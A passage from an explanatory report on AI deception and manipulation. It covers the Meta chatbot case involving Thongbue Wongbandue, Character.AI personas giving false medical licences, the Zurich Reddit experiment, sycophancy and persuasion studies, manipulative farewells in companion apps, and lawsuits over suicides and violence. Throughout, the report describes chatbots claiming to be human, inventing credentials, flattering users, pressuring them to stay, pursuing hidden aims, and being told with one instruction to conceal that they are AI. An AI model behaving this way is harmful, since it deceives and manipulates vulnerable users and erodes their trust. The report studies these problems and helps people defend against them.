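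This functional definition is broad enough that it may cover some hallucination. Park and colleagues do not count hallucination as deception in itself, but Kalai and colleagues trace it partly to tests that reward confident guesses, and a high test score is an outcome other than the truth. Under the definition in a later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), the false belief must benefit the system that causes it. This requirement is hard to apply to companion chatbots, because a longer chat benefits the company but has no obvious benefit for the software.

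A business can violate US consumer law on deception without intending to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Its policy statement (FTC, 1983) defines a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. The FTC (2016) applied the same test to advertisements disguised as other content.

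Suppose the airline's chatbot tells a customer that it is a human agent called Daniel. Whether this is deception depends on how deception is defined and how the chatbot came to make the claim.

| What happened | Ordinary definition | Functional definition | Consumer-law test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot picked up the name from old transcripts and used it once, and the customer believed it | No, because nobody meant to mislead her | No, because there is no pattern | Probably yes, because the claim is likely to mislead |
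| Training on customer ratings taught the chatbot to claim routinely to be human, and nobody at the airline noticed | No | Yes | Yes |
| The airline told the chatbot to claim to be human, but this customer saw through it | Only an attempt | Yes, if it regularly fools other customers | Yes, because a likelihood is enough |

The airline could still argue under the consumer-law test that people with refund questions do not care who is typing, although the FTC presumes that an explicit claim is material. The test also covers only commerce, so it may not apply to someone who deceives people without selling anything.

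### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. The friend was Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. Horwitz (2025) investigated his story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His family gave Reuters the full chat, which is about a thousand words long. In it he mentioned the stroke and his confusion. The chatbot professed feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting in person. He asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied, and when he asked where she lived, it gave him a street address and a door code. On the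 evening of 25 March he hurried to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

The transcript is strong evidence of what the system generated. The link to his death is less direct because he died from a fall, but he probably would not have been going to the station without the invitation. His daughter believes he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. The order of the messages supports her belief, since he asked for the address only after the chatbot had reassured him.

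Nobody at Meta wrote that reassurance. The company had more than 200 pages of internal standards on what its chatbots could generate, and Horwitz found no restriction in them on chatbots claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but declined to comment on the death. The lack of a rule does not prove that anyone intended users to believe Billie was human, so it is uncertain whether the case meets the ordinary definition of deception.

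The functional definition fits better because Meta's personas repeatedly made the false claim that they were real, and that claim was plausibly connected to a commercial goal. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas still flirted with users, suggested meetings and assured them that they were real. Current and former employees told Reuters that the company's policies reflected its emphasis on keeping people engaged.

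Wongbandue's stroke would not automatically lower the standard for deception under consumer law. The FTC judges a practice from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group only if the practice targets or mainly affects that group. But the agency also treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and a persona that insists it is human might well do that.

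### Invented medical licences

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-playing site Character.AI. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

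These are allegations, and the investigator was testing the chatbot, not seeking treatment. But the state may not need to prove that the chatbot deceived a patient, because it sued under a law against practising medicine without a licence, and that law allows an injunction without proof that anyone was injured.

Character Technologies could answer that Emilie is fiction. An actor who plays a doctor deceives nobody, and "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction. This defence weakens when a user asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state and receives a licence number. But a sincere question and a line of role-play can use the same words, so the company would need either a way to tell them apart or a rule that its characters never claim a real licence, which looks much easier to apply.

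A reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA also obtained false Pennsylvania licence numbers from other companies' chatbots, on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter used ready-made characters where possible and otherwise typed in a description that would produce a doctor. Users who write such a description have little reason to complain of deception, because they invented the doctor themselves. Ready-made characters such as Emilie are more worrying, because a person looking for help can find them by searching for a medical speciality.

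Presumably no company stored these false licence numbers. A model playing a doctor can make up a licence number just as it can make up a stranger's birthday, so the same sentence can be both a hallucination and part of a deceptive role.

Pennsylvania has had a task force looking for such chatbots since February 2026. In October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character Technologies' bankruptcy, asking for consumer protections in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that users had private conversations about their mental health with the site's characters, some of which present themselves as therapists and doctors. Seven states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). An outright ban applies whether or not the user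 knew that the therapist was software.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Intent is easy to establish when researchers set out to deceive people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025), and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) notes that the team wanted to measure whether AI could change people's minds and reviewed the comments before posting them.

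The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. Their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Reports differ on the number of accounts. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* mentions 13, while Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* gives 34, of which Reddit's spam filters hid 21. The figures agree if the 13 are the accounts that the filters did not hide.

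According to a draft of the results reported by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often other users marked their view as changed. The researchers decided not to publish the study, so that figure deserves little weight. The draft also said that users "never raised concerns" about AI authorship, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Some may have been suspicious without saying so. Reddit's filters caught most of the accounts, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the text.

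The researchers said that they had ethics approval, that they were studying a potential threat, and that "the benefits outweigh the risks" (The Express Tribune, *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*). The forum's moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. They had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an offline archive of the forum, which did not require deceiving users.

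The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

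People behave differently when they know they are talking to a bot, which is the best argument for the researchers. It may justify hiding the AI from volunteers, but it does not justify experimenting on people who never volunteered. The team also damaged its case by falsely telling the model in its instructions that the Reddit users had given informed consent, since somebody evidently knew that consent mattered.

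### How often people mistake a model for a human

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people identified models correctly 60% of the time in two-minute chats, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a harder version of the Turing test. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Llama 3.1 with the same instruction 56% of the time, which was statistically no different from chance. They chose the baseline systems, ELIZA (a scripted chatbot from 1966) and GPT-4o,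 23% and 21% of the time.

A longer conversation may help the judge identify the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a human. The study used GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from time and how much from the model. These models are now out of date, and their successors may be harder to spot.

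People in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine and try to identify it, but most people who receive a friendly message are not looking for a machine. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) recruited volunteers for a week-long trial to study how relationships form online. They told the volunteers they would be chatting with two people, but one partner was a language model.

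The trial imitated romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals build a relationship over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. The researchers also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations. In one operation they mapped, 87% of staff worked on making contact and building trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a fully automated scam, partly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the AI.

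The 22 people who completed the trial spent at least 15 minutes a day on WhatsApp with each of two partners, one AI and one human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI partner's messages, and other software added typing errors, split long texts and delayed the replies. The human partners had six hours of training and followed a similar plan. Both the AI and the humans kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

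With 22 people, those percentages mean roughly ten installations compared with four. The partners recommended different apps, which could explain some of the gap, and the human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their job, not experienced criminals. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending your savings to a stranger. The trial is better evidence that a model can pass as a friend for a week than that it would steal more money than a professional scammer.

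Some participants became suspicious. One asked whether her partner was using AI and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, but by then they knew to look for a model.

### Deception without a false sentence

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether safety filters could recognise the trust-building stage of the scam. They generated 250 artificial conversations and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations, and it flagged those few because of innocent remarks. Almost every message in such a conversation is kind and harmless on its own.

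Legitimate chatbots can mislead in a similar way. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) borrow the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale. The term describes misleading features that are built into a technology's ordinary operation and are so familiar that people stop noticing them. A chatbot may show the dots that appear when a friend is typing, or express sympathy in the first person. Narwane and colleagues argue that users take part in their own deception by applying the habits they use with people.

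Big sis Billie had several such features. Its messages sat in the same inbox as those from Wongbandue's family and friends, and beside its picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. These features could have suggested a real woman even if the chatbot had never claimed to be one.

Narwane and colleagues argue for their concept without testing it experimentally, and it risks covering every pleasant interface. A person who enjoys a chatbot's warmth and knows it is software has no false belief about what is speaking. The FTC's test provides a useful limit because it requires the overall impression of a practice to be both misleading and material. Under that test, typing dots on an airline's refund page probably wouldn't count as deceptive, but a check mark beside a persona that invites people to its apartment could.

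### What a label can fix

The obvious remedy is to tell users that they are talking to a machine, as Meta had done. Wongbandue's chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name.

According to the FTC's statement, fine print may not correct a misleading impression, and a general disclaimer may not cure a deceptive message. A label that the product contradicts is even weaker. Horwitz reports that New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Meta already showed one at the start, and a thousand words of chat can easily fit between reminders.

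An honest answer when a user asks would probably have helped Wongbandue more. Companies cannot assume that their models will give one. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models to maintain a human persona, then asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" in 300 sessions. The models never disclosed that they were AI. A one-sentence instruction was enough to override the disclosure safeguards in the models used for the trial. A company can remove that instruction from its own products, but a scammer will not, so disclosure works best with businesses that intend to obey the law.

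Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could check whether a suspicious conversation partner is human by setting tasks that people do better than models, such as certain kinds of counting. Such tests may stop working as models improve, and a lonely person may not want to test a new friend.

Even if everybody reads a label, it corrects only the belief that a human is speaking. Emilie's users would know that no human psychiatrist is typing, but some may still think that the company has checked the advice or that a licensed doctor supervises it. Nor would a companion's user learn from the label whether the companion's affection serves a sales target. It is uncertain how much labels change behaviour, because neither Jones and Bergen nor Gressel and colleagues compared labelled chats with unlabelled ones.

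Some people become attached to a chatbot even though they know it is a machine. Narwane and colleagues point to the tendency to treat humanlike things as human, which can persist even when a user knows better. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Reuters that companies can sustain use by appealing to people's desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". Labeling a chatbot as AI does not remove that desire. One participant in the romance trial said the model was a very good listener and made him feel heard and understood. It could have given the same responses without pretending to be human.

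## Manipulation: flattery, emotional pressure and engineered persuasion

A chatbot can also influence people who know it is a chatbot. Some of that influence is manipulation, which works around a person's judgment. In 2018, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions without the person noticing how it works on them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) adopts this account and stresses that the harm is not only financial. A customer who overpays because of a hidden influence loses money and some of her ability to decide for herself.

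Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* explains how the law professor Helen Norton distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion and deception. Manipulation is covert, whereas persuasion appeals openly to a person's reasoning and people know when they are being coerced. Deception requires a false claim about facts, but manipulation can use true statements. The airline chatbot sells an upgrade by hinting that a caring mother would not put her children in the cheap seats. The hint contains no threat and no factual claim to check, but it makes the customer worry that she is a bad mother. If the chatbot had compared the legroom and the price, she could have judged for herself whether to upgrade.

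### Hard cases

Flattery becomes manipulative when it replaces a judgment the user asked for. If someone asks whether her business plan is sound and an AI system calls it brilliant, she will probably take this as an assessment of the plan. She cannot see that the system produces such answers because people like them. Open flattery is usually harmless, because a user who reads "Great question!" at the top of every answer soon learns to ignore it.

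An emotional appeal can be true and still manipulative because of its timing. A charity's chatbot may fairly tell a donor that children will go hungry without her money, since that is a good reason to give. But if the system waits to say so until she mentions that her son is in hospital, because frightened parents give more, it manipulates her by choosing a moment when she is less able to weigh that reason.

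A bot that argues only one side is an advocate if users know whose side it is on. Voters can discount what a campaign's chatbot tells them about its candidate, as they would a leaflet. But a general assistant might omit the case against a product because the seller paid its developer. Users who don't know this have no reason to discount its answer, in which every sentence could be true.

The hidden-influence account has difficulty with guilt trips, because a person who hears "after all I've done for you" often recognises the tactic and gives in anyway. The account can cover some of these cases if the hidden part is the speaker's aim, but it seems more sensible to treat concealment as usual in manipulation, not required. The test is whether the influence depends on the person not thinking clearly about it.

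### Sycophancy

Training a chatbot on people's approval can make it sycophantic even if nobody wants it to flatter users. The developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The score does not show whether people liked an answer because it was right or because it agreed with them. If raters favour agreement even slightly, training can make the chatbot routinely agree with users.

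OpenAI had to withdraw a model for this reason. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas, and three days after the update the company began to reverse it. OpenAI wrote in early May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests and the trial with users looked good, and the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI released the update. This admission is good evidence that a developer can accidentally make its product more sycophantic while its usual measures of quality improve.

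In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts, all of which the researchers had chosen because readers had voted against the poster.

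The models also endorsed the harmful acts in 47% of the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. Cheng and colleagues excluded all other replies, which left 1,432 of the 6,560 statements for a typical model.

Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit had judged against them and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot either critical or about as sycophantic as commercial models. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for people who only imagined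 the conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical replies, which could have made people feel guiltier. The main results are also intentions reported just after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with their friends. The participants were discussing ordinary quarrels, whereas lawsuits over deaths and delusions describe much more dangerous kinds of agreement.

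Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to return. A defender of sycophantic chatbots could argue that users are therefore getting what they want. But the participants had come for advice, and many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had merely repeated their own view. This fits the hidden-influence account well, since people are unlikely to discount flattery that they mistake for an outside opinion.

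In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues attributed identical replies to either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies less when told they came from an AI, but the approval in them changed participants' judgment of the conflict just as much.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Sycophancy brings users back later, but some replies are aimed at stopping them from leaving. People often end a chat with a companion app by saying goodbye, as they would with a friend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in data from three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell signals to the app that the user is about to leave, and most of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases.

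The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

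The result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. It does not prove that the other companies wrote the pressuring replies on purpose. A model trained on romantic fiction might well produce pleas to stay without any instruction, and users create many of the characters on sites such as Character.ai. But a company that tracks how long people stay can notice that such replies keep them longer, and can decide whether to remove them.

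To test whether such messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of messages and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

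| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
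| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |

A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies, but the researchers did not test it on people. The other five all kept participants longer than the neutral reply. People who received the hook sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply.

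The hook kept people longer through curiosity, not enjoyment. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. In a sample of conversations where people had replied to a manipulative message, the researchers found that 75% had restated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a companion that had described grabbing their arm, but others were not. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

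Extra minutes of conversation are a small harm, and paid participants talking to a stranger called Jessie may not behave like someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. A friend might also use the curiosity hook. It is manipulative mainly because the companion may have nothing to tell the user, and the hook may serve only to delay the user's exit. A later summary from Harvard's HBS AI Institute reports that curiosity was less effective at holding people who perceived manipulative intent. Yet the hook did not make people more likely to intend to quit than a neutral goodbye did. Companies that rely on complaints and cancellations will therefore probably notice a companion that grabs people by the arm but miss the curiosity hook, which holds them longest.

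### Engineered persuasion

Developers can also train a chatbot to change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how this can be done, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

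The most successful training method used a reward model, as ordinary tuning on approval does, but it rewarded changes of opinion. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the far larger GPT-4o as OpenAI offered it in August 2024. Across the experiments, this kind of training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore build a strong persuader without the help or safeguards of a leading AI company.

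Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, a surprisingly small effect given how much people worry about targeted political messages. That result may not apply to an AI companion that has information about a user's fears and is designed to sell products.

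The more persuasive systems were often less accurate. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use information, it made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive. Telling another model to use made-up information increased its false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a chatbot that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

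None of this is obviously manipulation, since giving people evidence is normally the honest way to change their minds. Whether it is depends on why making many claims persuades people. They may weigh each claim and find some convincing, or they may see a long list and assume that the case must be strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, could not tell these explanations apart, but they found that participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. People were at least not checking the evidence well, and a system that deliberately exploited this would meet the definition of manipulation.

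### Are the effects large, and do they last?

The 2026 experiments tested some sceptics' claim that chatbots only do what human persuaders already do. They compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching from the same AI helped the debaters narrow the gap but not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and cut its replies from about 294 words to 55 to match theirs. In text, the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The result might be different in a face-to-face conversation with a skilled canvasser.

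The effects fade over time. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is a good reason to doubt that one conversation will change anyone's politics for life. But a temporary effect can still matter if a person acts on it straight away. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, the AI no longer affected a new donation decision, but the charity had kept the earlier donations. Companion apps can also renew their influence every evening, which none of these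 studies tested.

The participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, which few people would do on a normal day. The Zurich team's Reddit experiment took place in a more natural setting, but its figures are unpublished, so they cannot establish how persuasive AI is in everyday use.

Another objection is that the same techniques can do good. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories too. These results count against treating persuasive ability as a harm in itself. A rule that forbade chatbots to change minds would block both uses, while rules about concealed aims and false claims would still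 allow corrections that were open and accurate.

### Hidden incentives and warnings

It is easy to give a chatbot a hidden aim. Shen and colleagues asked 1,035 people to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden incentive. On the investment question, the harmful version pushed people to invest more, even in risky products. With other incentives, the chatbot encouraged users to depend on it or share more data. Some participants used a version with a beneficial aim or no hidden aim.

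Participants' agreement with a statement about their topic changed by nearly 16 points out of 100 on average. That figure includes changes in both directions and conversations without a hidden aim, so it does not measure successful manipulation. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief, which is a better indication of manipulation. The researchers measured beliefs only right after the conversation, and nobody invested any money.

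The European Union bans some manipulative AI, and an inspector enforcing such a ban would want software that recognises manipulation in a transcript. Shen and colleagues used several existing detectors to compute nine scores for their conversations. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how much people's beliefs changed, and the relationship was weak. Detectors may still be useful for finding attempts at manipulation, since an attempt can fail to change beliefs, but a low score does not show that a conversation had no effect on the user's beliefs.

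Live warnings look more promising. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the interface interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, then tagged suspect replies. Users could click to see which words applied pressure and what hidden aim they might serve. Participants moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

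This benefit is much larger than the one Cheng and colleagues found from revealing that a reply came from an AI. Unlike the word "AI", a warning that explains what the chatbot is trying to do gives the user something to resist. Some of the difference may be artificial, because the warnings also told participants which answer the researchers considered harmful. Every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether such warnings would turn people against honest advice. Even with the warnings on screen, 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance.

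The biggest obstacle is that the interface read the tactic from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, rather than detecting it independently. Smith and colleagues had first tried a language model that judged the text alone, but it agreed with human reviewers little more often than chance. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. A reliable warning may therefore require access to a chatbot's instructions and training goals, which usually only the company has. Customers would then depend on a company that had given its chatbot a hidden incentive to warn them about it.

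## Suicide, delusion and violence after long chatbot conversations

A companion app that prolongs the conversation when a user says goodbye delays most users by a minute or two. Families suing OpenAI and Character Technologies describe much worse outcomes, including suicides, psychotic episodes and a killing, after weeks or months of agreeable, emotional conversation. Most of their claims about the chatbots' role are unproven allegations, and nobody can tell from even a complete chat log what the person would have done without the chatbot.

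### Four cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that over about ten months he grew attached to Character.AI characters, mainly one based on *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from the people around him. Bloomberg Government reports her allegation that a chatbot used sexually suggestive language and asked whether he had a plan for suicide. According to the complaint, he wrote in his last exchange that he would come home to the character, and it urged him to do so. That reply is alarming given his earlier messages about suicide, but the software may no longer have had those messages in its input, and without them the reply is an ordinary line of romantic role-play.

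Character Technologies said in 2024 that he had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit, which the site allowed users to do. In court the company relied on the First Amendment, and the case settled before a court examined the facts.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a summary by lawyers on the plaintiffs' side, describes their allegation that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" him. He first used ChatGPT for homework help and later confided in it. The family alleges that by January 2025 it was giving him information about suicide methods. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes their claim that it was "drawing him away from his real-life support system".

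OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

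The two sides also count different things. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. A message urging him to call a crisis line would also mention suicide, so the 1,275 figure and OpenAI's could both be right. Together they suggest that the software detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. The two sides dispute what it generated between the referrals and whether a different response would have saved him.

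In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Soelberg's estate alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg had posted videos of some of his chats online, so part of the record does not depend on the plaintiffs.

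Soelberg had also gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. In the federal case, OpenAI first asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because of the parallel case in state court. The judge let both cases continue, reasoning that the model's part in Soelberg's suicide and its part in Adams's death were not necessarily the same question. Adams was not using ChatGPT, so no warning on Soelberg's screen could have protected her.

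On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. State authorities say ChatGPT answered the shooter's questions about timing, location, guns and ammunition (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). This official account is stronger evidence than a plaintiff's claim, but no court has tested it. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed, sued in May 2026, and a survivor filed another federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

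OpenAI responded to the widow's suit by saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. In a later motion in one of the Florida cases, the company argued that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The Florida case differs from the other three because the most damaging answers, as officials describe them, were probably accurate. Training a model to challenge delusions might have helped Soelberg, but it would not stop a model from answering a question about when a building is busy. To withhold those answers, OpenAI would have had to recognise a plan across many separate questions.

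### The wider group of lawsuits

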